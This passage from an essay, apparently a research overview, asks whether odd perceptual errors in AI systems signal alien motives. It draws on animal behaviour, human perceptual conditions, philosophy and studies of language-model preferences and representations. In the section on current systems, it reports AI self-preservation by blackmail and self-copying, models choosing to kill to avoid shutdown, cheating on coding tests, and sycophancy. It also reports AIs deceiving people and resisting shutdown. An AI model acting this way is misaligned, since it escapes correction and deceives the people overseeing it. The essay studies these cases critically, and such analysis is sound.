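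It is also unclear what the chicks take the rod for. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith tested a model of that idea and found little support for it. Chicks did tend to choose food that was red, thin or striped, as worms often are. Earlier researchers noticed that chicks called out to model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking at rods, which suggests they were trying to eat the rod rather than beg from it. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is just an accident of the chick's nervous system. Even so, nobody has had reason to doubt that the chick wants food.

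The beetles are a more extreme case. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* tried to mate with beer bottles. After finding several beetles on discarded bottles, the researchers laid four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts that six males mounted the bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them.

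One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals, according to WGBH's version of the same story. Beer could not have attracted the males, since the bottles had long been dry and the beetles did not gather at the opening. Females are golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also brown, with small bumps in the glass that reflected light, and Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour and the reflection. Rentz said in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that he found pieces of many beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged the males off.

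The beetle may want a female and mistake the bottle for one, which would mean it has an ordinary motive and bad eyesight. Or it may have a strange motive, wanting anything brown and shiny with bumps, which in the past was nearly always a female. A person who waves at a stranger by mistake usually stops on seeing the stranger's face, but the beetle never corrected itself, even very close to the bottle. That fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

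Biologists prefer to speak of a mating drive because they know what the drive is for. Males that approached brown, dimpled surfaces left descendants because those surfaces belonged to females. The agent in the coin game that Langosco and colleagues studied is similar, since a new situation separated two cues that had always coincided. Researchers could understand why the agent ran to the right because they knew what its reward had been. Biologists can understand the beetle in the same way because they know how natural selection works.

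So the beetle gives some support to the content route, but less to the idea that oddly framed goals stay inscrutable. Once Gwynne and Rentz had seen males on bottles, they could suggest the likely cues just by comparing a bottle with a female. Later bottles were mostly darker and lacked the bumps, which presumably made them less attractive without changing the beetles. But the researchers found the behaviour by accident, and knowing that beetles want to mate had not led anyone to expect that they would try to mate with bottles.

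People have drives of this kind too. Sweetness was once a fairly reliable sign of sugar. Someone who orders a diet cola knows it contains no sugar but enjoys the sweetness anyway. This seems normal because nearly everyone likes sweetness.

### People who perceive or want differently

People allow a different comparison, because one ability can change while most of the mind stays the same. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has some form of red-green colour blindness, usually because one type of light-sensitive cell in the eye is missing or altered. A man with the condition may pick an unripe tomato that others would leave, but he wants a ripe one. The condition is not known to come with any change in basic motives.

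The same seems to hold for people blind from birth, whose perception differs much more. Matsumoto and Willingham (2009) compared photographs of blind and sighted judo athletes at the Paralympic and Olympic Games just after winning or losing a medal match. Athletes who had never seen a face made much the same expressions as sighted athletes. Expressions are only indirect evidence about motives, but these suggest that winning and losing mattered to both groups in similar ways.

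People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, may fail to recognise even close relatives by their faces. They learn to rely on voices, hair or gait, and some avoid parties because they fear offending a friend. Their behaviour can puzzle someone who doesn't know about the condition. For example, a man who walks past his sister in the street may seem angry with her. The legibility route predicts this sort of misreading, and knowing that he has face blindness is enough to correct it.

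Pain is a partial exception, since it is both a perception and a reason to act. Cox and colleagues (2006) studied families in Pakistan with members who could not feel pain because of a change in a single gene. One boy performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. People like him can understand that injuries are bad and try to avoid them, but they lack the immediate urge to pull away. Losing a perception can therefore weaken a motive that normally depends on it.

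People with pain asymbolia apparently still perceive pain but are no longer motivated to avoid it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) described six patients with brain damage who could recognise painful stimuli but did not pull away or grimace normally. Some smiled or laughed. One interpretation is that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that these patients have lost the second. The philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that they have stopped caring about their bodies in general, which would explain why they also tend not to react to threats. On either account, they lack the usual motive to avoid a stimulus they know is painful. However, the condition is very rare, and researchers have had to rely on a few patients and those patients' descriptions of what they feel.

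Psychopathy is much more common and involves a lack of guilt and of concern for other people. People with the condition see and hear normally. Many of their aims are familiar, such as money, sex and status, but they pursue them with less regard for others. They may, however, be worse at recognising fear. Marsh and Blair (2008) pooled earlier studies and found that antisocial groups were worse at identifying fearful faces. Dawel and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathy was associated with difficulty recognising several emotions, so the problem may not be specific to fear. Glass and Newman (2006) found no such difficulty in the psychopathic offenders they tested.

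Dadds and colleagues (2006) suggest one reason for the disagreement. Boys with strongly callous traits were worse than others at recognising fear, but did about as well when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. The difference may therefore lie partly in where the boys look. People who care less about others may pay less attention to other people's eyes, in which case the motive would affect the perception. Alternatively, a child who seldom notices fear may never learn to care about it. The studies do not show which comes first.

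Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. One condition changes ability A but not B, and another changes B but not A. A and B then can't depend on exactly the same mechanism, since damage to it would affect both. Colour blindness and pain asymbolia together are good evidence that human perception and motivation rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. This rules out the strong claim that foreign perception must come with foreign motives.

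This evidence does not rule out a weaker statistical link, which is all the inference requires. Strange perception can sometimes occur without strange motives, and the two could still occur together more often than chance would predict. The human cases are also a poor test of whether a shared cause could produce both. A missing pigment in the eye has a local cause that nobody would expect to change what a person wants, whereas in a neural network the same training produces both the categories and the goals. A closer human parallel would be a child whose whole development had followed an unfamiliar course, but no ethical experiment could produce such a case.

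### What natural selection supplies

Animals provide a closer test of the shared-cause route, because natural selection shaped both their senses and their drives. It gave species very different senses but similar basic drives. If this held for every process that builds minds, it would be strong evidence against inferring strange motivations from strange perceptual errors.

Animals with very different senses share basic drives because of natural selection. An animal can find food by smell, sonar or sight, but one that doesn't seek food at all soon dies. Selection therefore allows many kinds of perception while removing most animals that don't eat, avoid danger or reproduce. People can predict what a bat will do in large part because they already know it has these drives. An AI has no such evolutionary history. Training might give it stable drives, but these would not necessarily include the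 ones people share with bats.

In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares an AI with an alien. He argues that even a scaly green alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Bostrom thinks its only goal could be something as odd as making paperclips, and that such a goal would be easier to build than a humanlike one. A programmer could easily write code to count the digits of pi stored in a computer's memory, but would struggle to write code that measures human flourishing.

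The first half of this argument shows convincingly that successful predictions about animals should not reassure anyone about AI. The second half assumes that somebody writes the goal down. Today's neural networks get their goals from training, and the goal with the shortest program may not be the one that training is most likely to produce. Knowing how a system was trained can also partly make up for the knowledge of evolution that observers lack. Brown and Young were able to use their maze agents' training history to predict which objects the agents would pursue, though only in a very simple setting.

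Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave a reason to expect different minds to have more in common. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people and aliens could talk to each other because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A mind needs some idea of separate things to manage space and materials, and it needs goals and ways to break them into smaller ones to manage time. It also needs to represent causes to work out which actions would bring about a result.

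Minsky's second argument is that simple and useful ideas are rare, so different minds will keep finding the same ones. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, went through the simplest possible computer programs in order. Of the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a kind of counting. He concluded that any evolving mind would discover arithmetic early, and that anything similar but not identical to arithmetic would be far more complicated.

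Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He also limited them to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of their surroundings. More advanced aliens might have concerns people could not understand, though people might still recognise how those aliens kept track of time and space.

Minsky and Bobrow's search also started with the smallest programs, whereas training adjusts very large networks that may solve a simple problem in a complicated way. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an example in a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It turned the numbers into waves and combined them using trigonometry. It got the same answers as the usual method, as Minsky would have predicted, but few people would choose to add this way.

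The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Minsky is mostly concerned with how a mind pursues its goals, and Bostrom with what those goals are. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still have to keep track of steel, plan ahead and notice when a machine broke. An observer could understand each step and still be surprised by the goal. Minsky's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that people could follow an AI's plans, but little reason to expect that they would share its aims. Being able to follow the plans helps in the legibility route, because it gives people a chance to discover their purpose.

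### Interpreting a mind without shared drives

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more general reason to think that no mind could be completely foreign. In essays from the 1970s, he considered how a listener could understand a speaker without first knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. The listener has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together from what the speaker says and does. Davidson argued that this is possible only if the listener assumes that the speaker is mostly right about their shared surroundings. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

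One of Davidson's examples involves two kinds of small sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past two friends, and one of them, who has good eyesight and a clear view, admires the handsome "yawl". The speaker may have mistaken the boat, but more probably uses the word a little differently. The listener can consider these two explanations only because the friends are looking at the same boat and agree about nearly everything else. Davidson later added that two creatures give their thoughts a definite subject by responding to the same object and to each other's responses.

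If this is right, a motivation that nobody could interpret is hard to make sense of. An observer who credits a system with a motivation must be able to say what the system tries to bring about, and that requires objects both can pick out. Even the colour-channel agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained meet this condition, because the agents and the researchers were responding to the same lines and gems.

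The argument offers limited protection. Charity requires broad agreement but allows any number of local differences, and a single difference about what counts as consent or as being switched off could cause serious harm. Charity also doesn't always pick out one interpretation. It could not distinguish a helpful assistant from an approval-seeking one that had so far behaved identically. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, so he would not have counted the tick as a successful case. Chatbots produce language, but philosophers disagree about whether they refer to things in the world as speakers do.

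A more pessimistic argument starts from how people usually understand each other. When a woman sees a colleague reach for a coffee cup, she can find a counterpart of his goal in her own mind and see what follows from it, without working out his motive from a theory. She can do this because a coffee cup means much the same to both of them, and because the goal is connected to similar skills, memories and habits in each. If an AI became as capable as a person by very different means, it might have something that looked like the same goal, but the connected things that determined what the goal led to could be missing from any human mind.

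People would then have to learn about the AI as they learn about ticks, by watching its behaviour and generalising. This works well for ticks because a tick never does anything very new. It fails when the situation changes, as it did for the beetles when bottles appeared in the bush. A highly capable AI would probably enter new situations often and might create many of them itself, so patterns people had noticed earlier could stop holding when they mattered most.

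This argument could be wrong in at least two ways. An AI that stays with familiar kinds of work may remain predictable even if nobody understands how it thinks. Some activities also constrain whoever takes part in them. A valid proof has to follow the same rules whatever produced it, and a negotiator has to make offers that the other side can accept. Observers might understand an AI fairly well in these areas even if their minds are nothing like its own. They would find it much harder to understand if it began to pursue something no person or animal had ever pursued.

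## What motives current AI systems show

Language models now carry out tasks in addition to answering questions, so researchers can look for strange motives directly instead of inferring them from perceptual errors. To do this, researchers have to distinguish a motive from a single odd output.

### Signs of a motive

Suppose a household robot once leaves a kitchen drawer open by two centimetres. It may have misjudged the distance. If it wants the drawer open, its preference should stay the same however the question is worded, and it should be willing to give up something else it values to keep it open. The preference should also predict what the robot does in new settings, such as an office full of filing cabinets.

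Researchers can test some of this with pairwise choices, by describing two outcomes, labelling them A and B, and asking the system which it prefers. Suppose they ask the robot 20 times whether it would rather have the drawers open by two centimetres or have its owner find a lost £10 note. They list each outcome first in half the trials, so a robot that always answers "A" would pick the drawers 10 times and show no preference. This robot picks the drawers 16 times. In another 20 trials, it picks the £10 note over fully closed drawers 14 times.

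A method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone turns such counts into a scale. It gives each outcome an average utility μ, which expresses how strongly the system favours it, and a variance σ², which expresses how much this changes from trial to trial. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two variances always add up to 1, choosing the open drawers 80% of the time puts them 0.84 above the note, and choosing the note 70% of the time puts it 0.52 above the closed drawers. The open drawers should therefore be 1.37 above the closed ones, and the robot should choose them in about 91% of trials. If the researchers now ask that question 20 times and get about 18 choices for the open drawers, a single scale describes the robot's answers well. If they get 10, it doesn't.

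Researchers can measure the trade-off by raising the value of the note until the robot chooses it over open drawers. But all of this tests only how the robot answers questions. A robot that says it prefers open drawers might still close every drawer it passes, so researchers also have to watch it at work.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

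The larger models gave surprisingly coherent answers. An incoherent model might, for example, prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the numbers inside the network, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

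Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have wanted. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are fitted to the model's choices. If a is the same for two countries, N₁ lives in the first are worth as much to the model as N₂ lives in the second when

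N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The figure of ten is less exact than it sounds, because the rate depends exponentially on the gap between the curves. If the gap were half as large, the rate would be about 3.2.

These preferences are objectionable but not strange in the sense used here, because people also care about lives and their own wellbeing, and many have valued some nationalities above others. The test was also poorly suited to finding strange motives, because it only offered outcomes that people had thought to describe. For example, some of the agents Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained cared about brightness in the green channel. The test would not have revealed that motive, because its outcomes involved things like kayaks and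 asteroids.

### How far the preferences depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the format of the questions affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let models say that they were indifferent. They report that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, then failed to replicate. The added option matters most for questions about the value of lives, since many people would refuse to rank two nationalities and a forced choice doesn't allow that answer. *Utility Engineering* had tried to account for indifference by averaging over both orders of the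 options, arguing that a model with no preference often keeps choosing the same letter and so averages to an even split. But a model that leans only slightly toward one option, and would have chosen indifference if it could, is still recorded as having a preference.

The task a model is doing can also affect its preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes was stable across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another.

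That figure compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, so chance alone would produce some spread. The typical shift between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Some shifts still changed which outcome the model preferred. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Anyone who had tested the model in only one setting could have misjudged how it valued human life. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read.

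Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared the original and its six variants with 30 fixed alternatives. Against any given alternative, a coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without time to reason and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The standard is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results still weaken the claim that larger models have more coherent values.

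### Preferences that do not motivate

A person who badly wants a charity to receive money will probably work harder on an essay if the charity gets the prize. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven language models. They first measured each model's preferences among policies and among lives saved in different groups. The resulting scales predicted choices not used to build them with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so the preferences were coherent by the usual test.

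The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other named one it ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

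| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urgent appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, or no stated prize | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse. Their work got worse when the prize was harmful, but a prize they preferred made no reliable difference. Perhaps they did not believe the prize was real, though they responded to the harmful one. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted which charities models recommended and which requests they refused. Stated preferences may therefore guide a model's advice without being goals it works towards.

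*Utility Engineering* is therefore weaker evidence of motives than its title suggests. The preferences it reports hold up fairly well when the questions are reworded, but they change with the task and often fail to predict how much effort a model makes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies that found substantial gaps between the values models state and those their choices reveal. Researchers will learn more about what a system wants from what it does when pursuing a goal means giving something up.

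### The evidence for alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on behaviour of this kind in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list six observations that, they argue, fit a theory of "alien drives" much better than the view that making AI nice is easy. They describe AI systems as steering in alien directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that every item on the list is distinctly human. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They point out that Hitler was a real person, so an antisemitic chatbot has a human example to copy. The table lists each observation with the most familiar motive that might explain it.

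| Observation | Familiar motive | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-copying programs and left itself messages | Protecting itself or its plans | Whether it would act this way outside such situations |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a fictional scenario | Survival | Whether they took the scenario to be real |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | Getting credit without doing the work | Whether it sought the score or just a finished task |
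| Grok, xAI's chatbot, made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler" | Hatred, or playing a part | Whether any lasting motive lay behind it |
| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update | Wanting approval | Whether approval was a goal or flattery a habit |
| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | Perhaps pleasing the user | Whether the chatbots aimed at anything of the kind |

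By the definition used here, the first five items support Barnett and colleagues, because ordinary people also care about survival, success and approval. The cheating is the most likely to reflect a lasting motive, because it happened regularly across tasks. It also resembles goal misgeneralisation in small game-playing agents, since training probably rewarded passing the tests and the model learned to pass them by any means.

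The last item fits the human reading less well. A friend who saw someone lose touch with reality would usually become alarmed, and few people would keep encouraging a stranger's delusions for hours with nothing to gain. If the chatbot was only trying to please, it had a familiar motive without the concern for the other person that normally limits that motive. That would be an unusual combination of ordinary motives, as in the human cases where one motive is missing.

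The two sides also mean different things by "alien", so the same six observations can support both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to count any drive that differs from what developers intended, and all six observations plausibly show behaviour that developers did not want. Barnett and colleagues count only drives that people do not have. The word could also refer to the mechanism behind a drive, which none of the observations reveals.

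The term "human" is almost as elastic, because people have done so many terrible things that nearly any harmful act has a precedent. Barnett and colleagues do not say what an AI would have to do to show a non-human drive. A fairer test would state this in advance. For example, it could count it as evidence against the human-drives theory if a model repeatedly gave up money, approval and its own survival to place a meaningless string of characters in documents, and as evidence for the theory if a model cheated only when cheating brought it credit.

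### Rare failures and adversarial inputs

Barnett and colleagues add that the listed behaviours are rare. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and most chatbots are not antisemitic. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats a chatbot's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

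Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained the models until they sounded friendly. Many goals could lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this argument would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

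The comparison assumes that good behaviour reveals as much about an AI's character as about a person's, which Krueger disputes. But the argument from training is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares. If friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a model's motives because models learned to imitate people, then blackmail may be weak evidence too, since people have written a great deal about blackmail. The two cases differ somewhat, because developers deliberately trained models to be friendly and presumably did not train them to blackmail.

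The supplement also cites the alien way models respond to strange adversarial inputs, such as prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety rules. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a rough guide to how a smarter AI would behave in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect the inputs a superintelligent AI gets from its environment to be adversarially selected.

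That reply works when the evidence is a single bizarre output. An input that makes a chatbot produce nonsense may not reveal a motive, just as the altered picture didn't reveal one in the Pong program. But the reply is not enough as a general answer. People attack commercial models all the time, and a system that searches through many plans can find cases that its own concepts handle badly, even if nobody is attacking it.

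### Legible goals in misbehaviour

Carlsmith did not find the misbehaviour of AI systems so far reassuring, but he noted that little of it matched the fear of alien motives. When AI systems had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for reasons observers could follow. Some were trying to be helpful or harmless as they understood it, some were trying to finish a task, and others had shifted from one recognisable persona to another. He allowed that a few might have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of something very strange, but he warned that this "could change fast".

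He also thinks that if we fully understood current systems, we might well find quite strange motives. Some of the written reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in work on scheming gave him a "creepy" impression of an alien mind, but he considers it an open question how to interpret such text. His remark is therefore about the goals visible in misbehaviour, which may be only part of what drives a system.

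Even a goal that is easy to understand can be hard to predict. Observers may recognise a system's goal only after it has misbehaved, just as the beetles on the bottles were easy to explain once somebody had seen them. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues doubted that strangeness matters much for safety, arguing that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous because that person's preferences would differ from other people's.

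### Looking for alien emotions

People's motives are closely tied to their emotions, so an AI with alien motives might also have emotions that no person has. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* is an essay by a self-described beginner who experimented with Claude and the open model Qwen. The author thought that language models might have some emotion without a human counterpart, lack one that people have, or find human ethical ideas too odd to paraphrase, but noticed almost no sign of any of these.

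Approaches that work with people often worked with the models. The models seemed to do better work after a little appreciation or an explanation of why the task mattered, which fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding about appeals for effort. The author also let the models write short stories, and all of them were about a character who has skills that nobody around needs and hopes, without much confidence, to find a use for them. The author thought this resembled a language model's situation but admitted it might simply be a common kind of story.

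The essay also cites a 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argued that language models have functional emotions, internal states that influence behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people, whether or not the model feels anything. If such states help drive behaviour, they are better evidence of a chatbot's motives than its description of its feelings. The essay's author found the broad similarities to human emotions convincing but noted that the paper might not have detected an emotion peculiar to machines. A search that starts from a list of human emotions can miss any that are not on it, and the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* had the same weakness.

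Several commenters warned against reading too much into such conversations. One pointed out that people readily see faces and persons where there are none, and are especially likely to make this mistake with language models because developers train the models to seem human. People can also easily lead a model towards the answer they hope for. The commenter compared this to attempts to teach gorillas sign language, where the teachers turned out to have done much of the leading. Another commenter gave a chatbot a name and a cartoon face as an experiment, and after about a week of daily conversation felt that there was something real behind it.

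A third commenter attributed nearly all the similarities to training on human data and warned that AI systems do not have to be like this. If so, the essay describes one way of building AI, and little can be inferred from it about others. The essay's author had expected to find differences, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the similarities. But two months of friendly conversation would probably not reveal a motive that appears only when a model has something to gain, so the essay is mild evidence at best.

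### Whether odd perception and odd motives go together

If strange perceptual errors predict strange motives, the models with the oddest errors should tend to have the oddest motives. Athreya and Malladi compared the visual errors of 45 models but not their motives. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences, as did Zhou and Ackerman, but neither study compared perceptual errors, so none of these studies can test this prediction. The behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list does not test it either, because none of it suggests that a model had misperceived an input.

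A proper test would measure perceptual errors and motivations in the same models. Researchers would have to match the models for general ability, because larger models make fewer mistakes and, according to Mazeika and colleagues, have more coherent preferences. Otherwise, a correlation might reflect only differences in size. The models would also need to have sufficiently different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, probably because they learn from much the same data, so 20 capable models would provide far fewer than 20 independent cases.

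Errors about images may be weak evidence of a model's motives, because many models that accept images process them in a separate component, which may have had little influence on what the model pursues. Errors about things that could plausibly be part of a goal would be better evidence, such as errors about whether a user is satisfied, a task is complete or an action is permitted.

Researchers could also test the content route directly. Suppose a model reliably mistakes a certain meaningless pattern for a cheetah, and its job is to help protect cheetahs. Researchers could tell it in words that the pattern is not a cheetah, then let it choose between spending money on real cheetahs and spending it on copies of the pattern. If it chose the real cheetahs, it would have an odd visual error but an ordinary goal. If it still spent money on the pattern, the error would have become part of its goal.

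## Whether imitating human data closes the two gaps

Today's leading models learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, so their representations and goals might come to resemble people's. That would close both the perceptual gap, which is the difference in representations, and the motivational gap, which is the difference in goals. Human data could also close only one of them.

Human data contain much more information about motives than about perception. A person who captions a photograph "panda eating bamboo" records almost nothing about the light that reached her eyes, and she has no reason to add that she would not have noticed a faint change to every pixel. But people write about motives constantly, in novels, court records and complaints about colleagues. A model trained on such text can learn a lot about what people want without wanting the same things itself.

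### Whether networks converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and captions are like two kinds of shadow cast by the same world, and a network that learned well enough from either would recover the same underlying structure.

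They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the vision model lists the k pictures it treats as most similar, and the language model does the same for the captions. The score is then

score = average over all pictures of (items on both lists / k)

With k = 10, a picture whose two lists share three items scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Better language models scored higher against the vision models, but only up to about 0.16, an average of about 1.6 shared items out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or reflected real differences between the models.

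"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. The more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. In line with this, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly.

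They also proved a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. If such a network learns perfectly, the similarity it assigns to a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Suppose pandas and bamboo each appear in 1% of scenes, and together in 0.5%. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the network represents them as closely related. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text, and both kinds of network would learn the same similarities. Results on colour give this some support. Language models trained only on text arranged colours roughly as people do, and so did a representation based on which colours occur near each other in photographs.

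Adversarial examples don't meet the one-to-one condition, because the original panda and the altered one are different pictures with the same description. The altered picture is also very unlikely to appear in the training data, so statistics about which things occur together do little to make a network group it with other pandas. Two networks could agree perfectly about ordinary scenes and still share an error that no person would make.

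### What later tests found

Some of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. On several common measures of similarity, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers score higher even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to find the scores expected by chance, then counted only agreement above that level. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the models still agreed significantly about which items were neighbours.

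*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) argues that this remaining agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

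Longer captions for ImageNet photographs increased agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision models on a measure that mainly reflects broad categories, but only 51–58% as high on one that reflects the full ordering of similarities. Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having overlapping Umwelten, a term they borrow from von Uexküll.

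They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved at reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) trace part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, but only 0.26 on short synthetic ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. With good captions, the agreement score passed 0.3, still well below the roughly 0.5 they found for two models of the same kind.

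All these scores compare machines with machines, and machines could converge on something that people do not share. Some of their agreement may come from a common design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, at 0.864 compared with 0.612 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared a wide range of vision networks with human brain scans. The features that best matched the brain were those that very different networks had all learned, and fewer than ten of them per network preserved most of the match. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models agreed more closely about pictures that people preferred for a caption than about pictures they rejected. But *MAME*, which used people's responses to explore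 which changes to a picture they can perceive, reports that models match people in high-level features and differ from them in low-level processing. Low-level processing is a natural place to look for the cause of errors that depend on faint changes to pixels.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to reading too much into any of these scores. It argues that measures based on correlation cannot resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a network that labels both cheetahs and a certain meaningless pattern "cheetah" might represent cheetahs and sometimes make a mistake, or it might represent "cheetah or pattern" and make no mistake. The content route depends on the difference between these two possibilities, but they produce the same similarity scores if the test pictures are ordinary photographs.

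### Training vision on human judgements

Developers can also train a vision model directly on data about how people see, rather than relying on captions to convey it. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Such answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted one large model to predict a limited set of them. They then used this model to produce judgements about a much larger set of photographs, and trained other vision models to match those judgements.

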